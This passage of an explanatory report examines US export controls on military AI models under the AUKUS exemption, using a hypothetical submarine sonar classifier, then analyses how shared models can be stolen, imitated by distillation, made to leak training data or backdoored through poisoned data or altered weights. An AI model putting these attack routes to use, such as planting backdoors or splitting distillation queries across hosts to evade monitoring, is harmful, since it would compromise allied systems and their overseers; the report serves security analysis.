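NATO bodies also cannot use the AUKUS exemption. NATO's maritime headquarters is at Northwood, near London, so a model sent there would meet the territorial condition. If the model met the other conditions, the Royal Navy could receive it at Northwood without a licence, but the exemption would not allow the Navy to pass it to NATO staff on the same site.

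One exception in ITAR, section 123.9(e), lets a foreign company reexport certain American components in its own military product to NATO, its agencies or a member government without asking first. The company must notify the State Department within 30 days. The exception also covers a few other governments, including Japan's, and the State Department has confirmed that it can apply to components exported under the AUKUS exemption. It excludes missile technology and significant military equipment, which includes all classified military items, so it could cover a minor component but probably not a submarine classifier.

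### A sonar model on its way to Norway and Japan

Suppose a company in Rhode Island wants to send its submarine classifier to a British firm in Plymouth. The firm is an Authorized User, but the company still needs a licence because the classifier is on the Excluded Technology List. By law, the State Department should decide within 45 days where practicable, or within 30 if the export relates to an agreement between the governments. These limits do not apply if Congress must be notified. The British firm will have to sign Form DSP-83, at least if the model is classified.

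In Plymouth, the firm fine-tunes the model on British recordings. It needs no further permission if the licence covers this work, but it has to monitor which employees can see the weights. One engineer is a dual British and Canadian citizen. ITAR has a separate exemption for giving dual nationals access to classified items. The engineer qualifies if they work for an eligible organisation within the three AUKUS countries and hold a security clearance equivalent to American SECRET or higher.

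The firm then sells the derived model to the Australian navy. The AUKUS exemption would cover most reexports from Britain to Australia, but the sonar exclusion applies again, so the firm needs American permission. The 30- and 45-day limits cover exports from the United States but not reexports, so this second American decision has no such deadline. Britain may also require an individual licence, as it did while the October 2025 general licence was in force. The American company could have saved time by naming the Australian navy in its original application.

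Suppose an Australian warship carries a sonar model to Japan. This is not a reexport, because the same navy keeps the model and uses it as before. But if the software fails in Yokosuka and a contractor from Plymouth flies out with a corrected copy, handing that copy to the crew is a transfer outside the AUKUS countries. The exemption for supporting the armed forces was meant for visits like this, but it does not cover this model, because the sonar is on the excluded list. Unless an existing licence allows the delivery, the contractor needs American permission to give the navy a corrected copy of a model it already has.

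While the ship is in port, Japan asks Australia for a copy, and Norway asks Britain for one. Both transfers need American authorisation, even though Norway is a NATO member, and the exemption in section 123.9(e) probably does not cover either of them. Britain must also apply its own law to Norway's request, and Australia must apply its own to Japan's. Australia might need British consent as well, depending on the contract with the firm in Plymouth.

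If the model instead distinguished tanks from cars in radar images, and it was unclassified and no other exclusion applied, Rhode Island, Plymouth, the Australian forces and the contractor in Yokosuka could all exchange it without an American licence. Only the requests from Norway and Japan might need American permission.

### When is a derived model still American?

The Norwegian request assumes that the United States still controls the model after British engineers have changed its weights. That is very likely for ordinary fine-tuning, but ITAR has no rule written for derived models, and the State Department did not address them when it revised the exemption.

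The fine-tuned classifier could count as an altered copy of the American file, a British product made from American technical data, or a British product with an American part inside. It remains under American control in all three cases. The British firm would have a weak argument if it objected that training has changed every number in the file, because it started from the American weights to avoid training a model from scratch.

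A separate adapter file is harder to classify. Suppose Norway already has the original model under an American licence, and Britain sends only its adapter. The firm can say that it trained the adapter on British recordings and that the file contains none of the American weights. The State Department can reply that the firm calculated every number in the adapter by running the American model, and that the adapter is useless without that model. Britain needs permission if "produced from" American technical data means that the data were necessary to make the product, but may not need it if the phrase means that the product must contain some of the data.

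Distillation raises the same doubt more sharply. The firm could run the American classifier on 100,000 unlabelled British recordings and use its scores to train a new model with a different design. The new model would contain no American weights or code. The firm could compare this to testing a British sonar with an American measuring instrument, which does not normally make the sonar American. But unlike an instrument's readings, the scores would pass on much of what the American engineers had taught their model. The State Department would have good reason to claim control over the new model, though it is not obvious that the existing wording supports that claim.

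A model that the British firm trains from scratch on only British recordings could be easier to classify. If an American engineer helped under the AUKUS exemption, the Authorized User terms cover the model even though its weights are entirely British, because those terms depend on where the help came from.

Repeated training doesn't clearly end American control either. After ten rounds of fine-tuning in three countries, the original model may contribute very little to the latest version's accuracy, but ITAR sets no minimum share for its controls to apply. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a numerical test for fine-tuned versions of open models, based on the amount of extra computation. A similar test would be easy to apply to military models, but it could miss a few hours of training on secret recordings, which may add more military value than months of training on public ones.

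Partners can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance which derived models count as American and asking the State Department to approve that definition as part of the licence. Otherwise, a British firm that hopes to sell to Norway and Japan has a reason to refuse American weights and advice, even if its own model is worse.

### Should the three countries narrow the list?

In May 2026 the defence ministers promised to take "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the US Department of War. It is unclear whether the list had been narrowed by December 2026. *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation among Australia, the United Kingdom* (2026), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, shows that the exemption itself had not changed by 10 June, but it does not include the list. The State Department has promised to publish any changes to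 the list in the Federal Register, where no amendment fulfilling the ministers' promise had clearly appeared. The August 2026 rule on intelligence software did not narrow anything.

Supporters of a shorter list of excluded technologies can point to the partners' plans. The first signature project concerns payloads for undersea drones, and the list includes sonar that identifies submarines and know-how for classified payloads. One commenter told the State Department that the entry on submarine design would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. Supporters can also argue that approval would take too long. The partners retrained models during a flight at Upavon, and even a 16-day wait would make that impossible unless an earlier approval covered each new version.

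The State Department answered that case-by-case review of submarine technology is still necessary to protect it. In a dispute over missile items, it also explained why it does not want exporters to interpret certain technical terms themselves. If a company describes an item wrongly in a licence application, an official can correct the mistake before anything leaves the country. Under the exemption, the company checks its own item, and a mistake may go unnoticed until after delivery. This argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment, because nobody can reliably recall a model sent in error.

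The State Department could limit the sonar entry to classified items, as it has for much of the equipment in the same category. Companies could then share unclassified sonar software freely. This would probably not help with the P-8A algorithms, because a model trained on secret submarine recordings is likely to be classified itself. A project licence covering all three countries and every later version would help more, and the State Department could issue one without changing the list.

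## How a shared model can be stolen, imitated or tampered with

Export rules work on companies and governments that want to stay within the law, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service from going after the submarine classifier. Each ally that receives the model gives that service another target. It could steal the weights, capture a drone that carries them, or train an imitation on the model's outputs. It could also try to recover the secret recordings used to train the model, or tamper with the partners' pooled data.

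| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Is one weak partner enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Access to a computer that holds the file, or an insider who has it | A working copy | Yes, if that partner holds the weights |
| Capture of equipment | The drone or aircraft, and a way to read its memory | A working copy and the hardware around it | Yes, though closeness to the enemy may matter more than weak security |
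| Imitation by distillation | Many outputs and the inputs that produced them | A similar model, often a worse one | Yes, even if that partner has only an account |
| Recovery of training data | The weights or an account, and usually some idea of what to look for | Parts of the data, or hints about them | Yes, and the data may belong to another partner |
| Tampering | A way to change data or weights that the partners accept | No copy, but a model that fails when the attacker wants | Yes, if the others use its contributions |

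### Theft by intruders and insiders

In 2024, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 distinct methods of stealing a model's weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The researchers also estimated which methods were feasible for which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. These estimates are expert judgements about what an attacker could do, and they don't include the yearly chance that a theft succeeds.

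The largest models have some protection from theft because their files take a long time to copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an intruder who has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server but cannot plug in a USB drive, so must send them out over the network. A language model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the intruder can send 10 megabits per second without anyone noticing, copying the model takes about 18 and a half days, which gives the defender time to detect the theft. If the intruder can compress the file to a tenth of its size, copying takes less than two days.

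The 40-megabyte sonar classifier would take 32 seconds to send out, so its size gives it almost no protection. Research on large civilian models therefore understates how easily a model this small could be stolen. But it also overstates the risk of theft from a classified network, which normally has no open connection to the internet, so an intruder would struggle to send out anything at all.

An insider may be able to steal a model's weights without breaking in over the network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft and warns that one could take years of research in minutes. It cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access. Sharing a model with two more countries and their contractors increases that number.

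In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. The department describes documents, not model weights, but documents can be enough to help a rival build its own model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that sometimes even a conversation is enough. It lists 44 ways to obtain the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. This knowledge can't be locked away as a single file, and joint development exposes it more than other forms of sharing do. For example, a British engineer who worked on the sonar model could explain over dinner how the team filtered out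 the noise of merchant ships.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Taken literally, that includes military models, but the report surveys general-purpose AI, so it is weak evidence about systems such as sonar classifiers. A defence ministry whose shared model was stolen would have good reasons to keep quiet, and might not know about the theft, since copying a model leaves the original file in place.

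Hackers have stolen other allied secrets from a contractor. In July 2016, an intruder got into the network of an Australian aerospace subcontractor with 50 employees, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, did not find out until November. According to an AFP report on Space War, the intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including data on the F-35 fighter and the P-8, the type of aircraft that later carried the AUKUS sonobuoy algorithms. *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor* (Morris, 2017) reported that Australian and American officials confirmed the theft and that the attackers may have been Chinese.

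The stolen data fell under ITAR, and one IT employee looked after the firm's whole network, according to Defence Connect. American export law still applied to the data in Australia, but it did not ensure that a small firm could protect them. The intruder began copying about two weeks after breaking in and took 30 gigabytes, equal in size to 750 copies of the sonar model. The case is a limited precedent because officials said the data were unclassified. A model trained on secret recordings should be kept on a better-protected network, but someone has to check that it is.

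### Capture of equipment

An undersea drone carrying the sonar model goes where enemy submarines are, with no crew to defend it or destroy its computer. If it breaks down, an enemy navy might pick it up. Extracting the model's weights from the drone's memory could be easy or nearly impossible, depending on how the owner protected them. The navy would also have the drone's microphones and processor, so it could test its own submarines against the complete system.

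The owner will usually notice that a drone is missing, whereas a copied file can go unnoticed. But the owner may not know whether the drone sank or the enemy recovered it, and so may not know whether the model on it is still secret.

Studies of weight theft offer little help when the model is aboard an unguarded drone on the seabed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, for example, excludes hardware security and physically present attackers, which is reasonable for a guarded data centre but not for such a drone.

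The risk that an enemy captures a shared model depends more on how many vehicles carry it than on how many countries share it. As an invented example, suppose the AUKUS partners operate 300 drones carrying the model, and an enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of capturing any given drone and reading its memory. If captures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. With 600 drones it is about 45 per cent. Australia could lose the model without being careless, because its drones patrol closest to the enemy.

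### Imitation from a model's outputs

Distillation requires only a model's outputs and the inputs behind them, so an attacker doesn't need to break in or get hold of a drone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that attackers can pick the skills they want by choosing what to ask. It also notes that the technique gets around the defences American companies have built to protect their weights. Many developers also use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models.

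The best evidence of large-scale imitation comes from commercial language models. In February 2026, the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their systems on answers from its Claude models. The developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

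CNAS cites an outside researcher's estimate that these exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. If the tokens were divided equally, each company would have received 50 to 133 billion. By another estimate, DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS says the extracted amount exceeds this "by orders of magnitude", but on these figures each company's share, though still large, would be about 8 to 21 times as much.

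OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a second campaign, which began on 1 July 2026 and targeted the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that OpenAI normally hides from users. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found related activity by more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not say whether a single organisation was behind the whole campaign.

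American security agencies have since made broader accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and says they extracted billions of tokens, partly through intermediaries that concealed where the requests came from. The advisory has at least one problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

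The companies making these accusations compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. More recent claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rest largely on unnamed sources, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported distillation campaigns, so somebody is probably collecting outputs on a large scale.

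It is much less clear how much the imitators gain. Measuring this would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS points out that nobody outside the companies has what they would need to do so. CNAS instead infers a benefit from the companies' effort. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and reported, in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do but can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper one.

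OpenAI also ran an experiment, which it published on 20 November 2026 and describes in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The researchers took a "student" model that had already had its general training and trained two versions of it on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cyber security. One version learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other only from what an ordinary user sees. The version with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, after further training it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other version did better with less. The experiment compares two kinds of distillation, so it shows what the hidden reasoning adds, not how much a student gains from distillation overall. The result suggests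 that hiding the reasoning protects a model less than one might expect.

<br>

All this applies only loosely to a sonar classifier. Anyone with a payment card can open an account with a commercial provider, but a military host serves only users it has vetted, so an attacker would find it very hard to create 24,000 fake accounts. The classifier also returns a single number, which gives an attacker far less to learn from than a page of reasoning.

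A patrol with 16 buoys, though, produces 5,760 scores an hour, so someone who saved every recording with its score would have 100,000 pairs after about 17 hours. Most of the recordings would contain waves and fishing boats, so the imitation might learn very little about submarines. But an insider at an ally with hosted access could collect the pairs through normal use, and the host would see no unusual requests.

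If several hosts run the same model, each may miss an attack that would be obvious to a single host receiving all the requests. Suppose each of the three AUKUS countries investigates any user who sends more than 10,000 requests a day. An attacker with an account in each country could send 6,000 a day to each host, or 18,000 in total, without triggering an investigation. CNAS describes the same weakness in commercial AI, where one model may be available from its developer and from two cloud companies.

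Stolen access is a realistic starting point for distillation, which requires only the ability to use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic opened its Mythos model to selected testers only, because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for a general release. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online chat got in on the day of the announcement, with help from a member who worked for a contractor. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts that knowledge from an earlier data breach also helped them. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These accounts describe people using the model, not taking its weights.

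### Secrets that a model gives back

A partner may be willing to share a model but not its training data. Sharing a language model can still expose some of that data, because language models can reproduce some of the text they were trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with the other 50.

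The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token. For a 50-token passage, that chance is about 60 per cent (0.99⁵⁰) if each probability is 0.99, but only about 0.5 per cent if each is 0.9. A model therefore has to give every correct token a probability close to 1 to reproduce a passage reliably, which usually means it has memorised the passage.

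Someone who holds the weights can calculate these probabilities directly instead of prompting the model repeatedly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) did this with models whose weights anyone can download, and found that they memorise some, but not all, of their training data. Memorised text must be stored in the weights, so an owner that shares them also shares the text, even if its own software never displayed it.

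Hosted access does not remove the risk that users will extract a model's training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models with the access an ordinary user has. It recovered two complete books almost word for word, including *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced some book text without attempts to bypass their safeguards. But most attempts recovered only part of the first chapter before the output diverged from the real text. The researchers usually tried each book only once, so the results are a lower bound on what can be extracted and do not show which model memorises most.

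Famous books are also easy to recover because they probably appear many times in the training data, and the testers knew how they began. A secret Polish report might appear only once, and an attacker would have to guess its opening words. The experiments show that recovery is possible, but NATO can't use them to estimate how likely it would be for such a report.

NATO's language models can hold secret reports in their weights only if engineers fine-tuned them on those reports, and NATO has not disclosed whether they did. If they did, an Italian officer might receive a sentence from a report that Poland had withheld from Italy, even without attacking the model.

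The sonar classifier outputs only a score, so it cannot reproduce a recording. Someone with the weights could still run sounds through it and look for unusually high confidence. High confidence on one rare type of submarine would probably mean that the partners have recorded that submarine, which would be useful for its navy to know. The experiments on books don't show how well this would work with sonar.

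### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker may want to tamper with a model rather than copy it, so that it works normally in tests but fails when the attacker chooses. For example, the model might give a low score to any submarine that makes a particular sound. Engineers call this hidden reaction a backdoor. An attacker can create one by adding false examples to the training data, which is called poisoning.

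*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor in a language model stayed nearly the same as the training set grew, rather than rising in proportion, as once seemed likely. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The share of the data that an attacker had to control therefore fell sharply as the training set grew. Fine-tuning showed the same pattern.

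Suppose the three AUKUS countries pool a million sonar recordings each, and an attacker has slipped a few hundred false ones into Australia's. If sonar models behave like the language models in the experiment, the two million good recordings from the other countries would do little to reduce the effect of the false ones, and the joint model would be only as safe as the least secure of the three collections.

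Souly and colleagues did not test sonar models, though, or language models as large as today's biggest. Fewer people also handle military data than text from the internet, and an analyst labels each recording. An attacker would need to gain access to one partner's data or mislead its analysts. An enemy navy might be able to mislead them, because it controls how its submarines sound within range of allied buoys.

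Someone could also change the weights directly. At Upavon, the partners exchanged models and retrained them during a flight. In such a system, an intruder who controlled one country's ground computer might send altered weights to another country's drone. The receiving country could test the weights first, but this takes time, and a test won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to include the sound that triggers it.

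Tampering spreads harm further than theft does. A classifier stolen from Britain still works for all three navies until the enemy adapts. If someone tampers with it, all three may miss the same submarine on the same day, and each may take the others' silence as confirmation that nothing is there.

### One holder, three holders and 32 holders

Each additional holder of a model's weights makes theft more likely. Suppose each holder has a yearly chance p of losing the weights, and the holders' risks are independent. One holder then keeps them safe for the year with probability 1 − p, and all n holders do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 1 per cent only as an illustration, because nobody has published a measured rate.

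| Independent holders | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3, one for each AUKUS country | 3.0% |
| 11, NATO and ten members with their own copies | 10.5% |
| 30, ten organisations in each AUKUS country | 26.0% |
| 32, one for each NATO member | 27.5% |

AUKUS has three members, but a model may go to a laboratory, a navy and several contractors in each country. If each country had ten holders, AUKUS would carry nearly the same risk as an alliance of 32 states with one copy each. The Australian firm that lost the aircraft data in 2016 would have counted as one of those holders.

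The risk of loss grows with time as well as with the number of holders. Over ten years, the chance of at least one loss is about 10 per cent with one holder, 26 per cent with three and 96 per cent with 32. A sonar model may be out of date by then, but any recordings recovered from it could still be sensitive.

If NATO keeps the weights on one host and gives 32 members access, the risk of losing the weights falls to 1 per cent. The host will probably attract more attackers than any single member, but even if that raised the risk to 5 per cent, the risk would still be well below 27.5 per cent. Stolen logins are a separate risk. If each member has a 1 per cent chance that someone steals and misuses a login, the chance of at least one such case is again 27.5 per cent. The intruder might collect enough outputs to start imitating the model before the host closed the account.

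Holders also differ in how well they protect a model. Suppose two AUKUS partners each have a risk of 0.5 per cent and the third has a risk of 10 per cent. The combined risk is 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.9, or 10.9 per cent, nearly all of it from the third partner. Halving the risk at both of the careful partners lowers the total only to 10.4 per cent, while halving it at the third lowers the total to 5.9 per cent. The owner should therefore spend its next dollar on helping the weakest partner, even if that partner is abroad.

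In a larger group, one weak member matters less. With 31 holders at 0.5 per cent and one at 10 per cent, the total risk is 23 per cent. Bringing the weak holder up to the standard of the others would still leave a risk of 14.8 per cent, because there are so many holders.

The formula also assumes that losses by different holders are independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same software. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw that opens every holder's system, and each holder has a further independent risk of 0.5 per cent. An individual holder's risk is still almost exactly 1 per cent. But with 32 holders, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.995³³, or about 15 per cent, instead of 27.5 per cent. If all the risk came from the common flaw, the chance would be 1 per cent.

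A common weakness makes a leak less likely because the losses come together in the same bad year instead of being spread over many. For theft, this is a benefit, since an enemy with one copy of the classifier gains little from 31 more. But the comparison assumes that each holder's own risk stays at 1 per cent. Connections between partners can raise that risk, for instance when passwords stolen from a contractor give an attacker access to a navy's systems.

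The number of partners affected matters much more with tampering. If 32 members each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of running an altered model, the chance of all of them doing so in the same year would be 0.01³², which is practically zero. If they all took updates from one host with a 1 per cent chance a year of sending out an altered model, the chance would be 1 per cent.

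## Does sharing with allies speed up proliferation?

A higher chance of losing a model is not by itself a reason to refuse it to an ally. The loss does harm only if an adversary can do something with the copy that it could not soon have done anyway, and the owner still has to set that harm against what the alliance gains. The full case against wide sharing therefore needs four premises:

1. Each additional holder gives the model more ways to get out.
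2. An adversary that obtained the model could use it.
3. The adversary would not soon have had an equally good one anyway.
4. The expected harm exceeds the benefit of sharing.

If all four are true of a model, its owner should share it with very few partners or none. Otherwise, this argument gives no reason to withhold it.

### Does each ally add a way out?

Sharing a model with more allies gives thieves more computers to break into and more people to bribe. An ally can also pass the model on deliberately, as some allies have done with exported arms.

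Canada restricted defence exports to Turkey, a NATO ally, in 2019. Turkey then pressed Canada to allow the sale of the MX-15, a camera and targeting system made by the Canadian company Wescam, for use on its TB2 armed drone. According to ProPublica, Turkey's foreign minister told his Canadian counterpart that the cameras would go only on drones protecting civilians in Syria. The Turkish defence ministry promised not to export them to anyone else. Six months later, Azerbaijan was using TB2s with these cameras in its war against Armenia. Canada suspended the export permits in October 2020, which stopped further deliveries but did not affect the cameras already in Azerbaijan.

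Photographs of crashed drones revealed the cameras' origin. If Turkey had passed on a model instead, Canada might never have found out. The case also suggests that the number of allies holding a model is a crude measure of the risk. Turkey had a close partner at war and a drone industry looking for customers. An ally with neither would have less reason to break its promise.

An owner can share a model without creating another holder by hosting it and giving the ally access over a network. This works for a headquarters with a reliable network, but not for a patrol aircraft that has to work offline.

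Refusing to share may not reduce the number of targets either. If the United States withholds its submarine classifier and Australia trains its own, a foreign intelligence service has two classifiers to steal. But the Australian one would reveal only what Australia has recorded, so refusal still protects American secrets, even if the alliance as a whole is no less likely to lose a model.

### Could an adversary use the copy?

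A state can own a new weapon without being able to fight with it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations by whether states have both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

The theory predicts that an innovation will spread quickly if it is cheap and fits into existing units. If it is expensive, fewer states will adopt it, and some of those that don't will look for a substitute, such as an alliance with a state that has it. If it forces officers to give up familiar jobs and habits, even a rich state may fail to adopt it. An aircraft carrier is hard to adopt for both reasons, because a navy has to pay for the ship and then learn to fight with aircraft instead of guns.

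Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. When Horowitz applied his theory to terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, critics argued that size would be a better measure. Officials therefore have no agreed test for predicting whether a particular navy could absorb a stolen model.

The theory only partly fits a copied model. Theft nearly removes the financial barrier to obtaining the file itself. But to hunt submarines with it, a navy also needs aircraft, buoys, data links, trained operators and a doctrine for what to do after an alert. If, for example, all this costs $2 billion and developing the classifier would cost another $20 million, stealing the classifier would save the navy only about 1 per cent of the total.

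Obtaining the model would do little for a navy without patrol aircraft, but a navy that already flies them has made the expensive changes and needs only the model file. The need for those changes therefore protects the model's owner mainly against weak adversaries, and strong adversaries are also the most capable of stealing the model.

Even a weak force can sometimes rely on another state for the organisation it lacks. ProPublica reports that when Turkey sent TB2 drones to the government in Tripoli in 2019, it also sent pilots. A large state could similarly send people to help a smaller partner use a stolen model.

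A stolen submarine classifier would also be hard to adapt. The AUKUS partners have presumably trained it mainly on the submarines they expect to hunt, including China's. If China stole it, the model would be good at detecting China's own submarines. To find American ones, China would have to fine-tune it on recordings of American submarines, which are much harder for China to get. China would still gain something from the model's ability to filter out whales and merchant ships.

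The copy would be more useful for hiding submarines. Chinese engineers could test their own submarines against the model, then change the boats' speed or machinery until the scores fell below the likely alert threshold. This would require some engineers and a computer, but no new doctrine for hunting submarines. Adoption-capacity theory is about states that want to use an innovation in war, so it is a poor guide to what a state needs to defeat another state's innovation.

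Some language models require much less of whoever obtains them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated attacks against computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to *Open-weight models*, by the American research institute Epoch AI, its researchers used the later GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Attacks on real targets may cost more, since AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Still, an organisation that already employs hackers could use such a model without reorganising itself.

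### How soon would the adversary have had one anyway?

Keeping a model secret helps its owner only until an adversary has one that is equally good. For general language models, researchers can estimate how long that takes from open-weight models, which any government can download. If open models are four months behind, an adversary would wait at most about four months for comparable performance, and less if its own laboratories have better models than they publish.

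Epoch AI measured this lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines results from many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

The figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, which is a generous test. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5).

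Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Leading companies also withhold some of their best models, so the comparison doesn't include those models.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber operations, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested models on 70 separate tasks in subjects such as cryptography and finding software flaws. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

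AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, an attack it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not the leading model when it was released, so the headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer of them.

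By October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. The two institutes used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber operations at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A later joint test by CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder. AISI warned that its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large advances that two closed models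 made in April 2026.

For most military uses of a general model, such as summarising reports, a few months of exclusive use are probably worth little. Stealing the weights also saves an adversary only the time it still needs to catch up. If it would match the model four months after release and steals the weights after three, it gains one month. For a model that can attack computer networks, even one month could matter, because defenders may need that time to repair the weaknesses the model can find.

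None of these estimates applies to the submarine classifier. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and nobody appears to have published a catch-up time for models that depend on secret recordings or sensor data. That time would be hard to estimate because a researcher would need access to the secret model for comparison.

Rivals may also catch up more slowly in military AI because they can't easily get the data. A company that wants a better language model can buy more computers, collect more public text and imitate its competitors' answers. A rival navy can't buy more computers to find out what an allied buoy recorded in the Coral Sea. Epoch found open models about seven months behind on a test that used photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture, but anyone can collect photographs like these.

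China knows how its own submarines sound, but it lacks an accurate idea of which ones the allies can hear and at what distance. It might work this out slowly by noting when allied aircraft follow its submarines, but it couldn't learn this from any open-weight release. Its advantage from a stolen classifier could therefore last for years, until the allies changed their sensors and retrained the model or China introduced new submarines.

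### What does refusal cost?

The expected harm from sharing is roughly p × u × h × t. Here p is the extra chance that sharing leads to a loss, u is the chance that the adversary can use the copy, h is the harm the adversary does with it each month, and t is the number of months before the adversary would have had an equivalent anyway or the copy goes out of date.

Suppose sharing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of loss, the adversary has an even chance of using the copy, and each month of use does $10 million of harm. For a general model with a four-month lag, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 × 4, or $0.4 million. For a sonar model with a five-year lag, it is $6 million. An owner who valued sharing at $2 million would share the general model and withhold the sonar model.

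All these numbers are invented, and h is especially hard to estimate because the harm might be a lost submarine. The benefit is just as uncertain, since it depends on what the ally would do without the model. The ally might fight with an incompatible system, which would be a problem on every joint patrol, whereas a theft may never happen. It might also build its own model or buy one elsewhere, and the history of armed drones provides some evidence about that possibility.

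In 1987, the United States and several partners created the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Exports in this category face a "strong presumption of denial", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Most drones in 1987 flew one way, like missiles, but the rule later also applied to the Predator and the Reaper, which return to base and which many governments wanted to buy.

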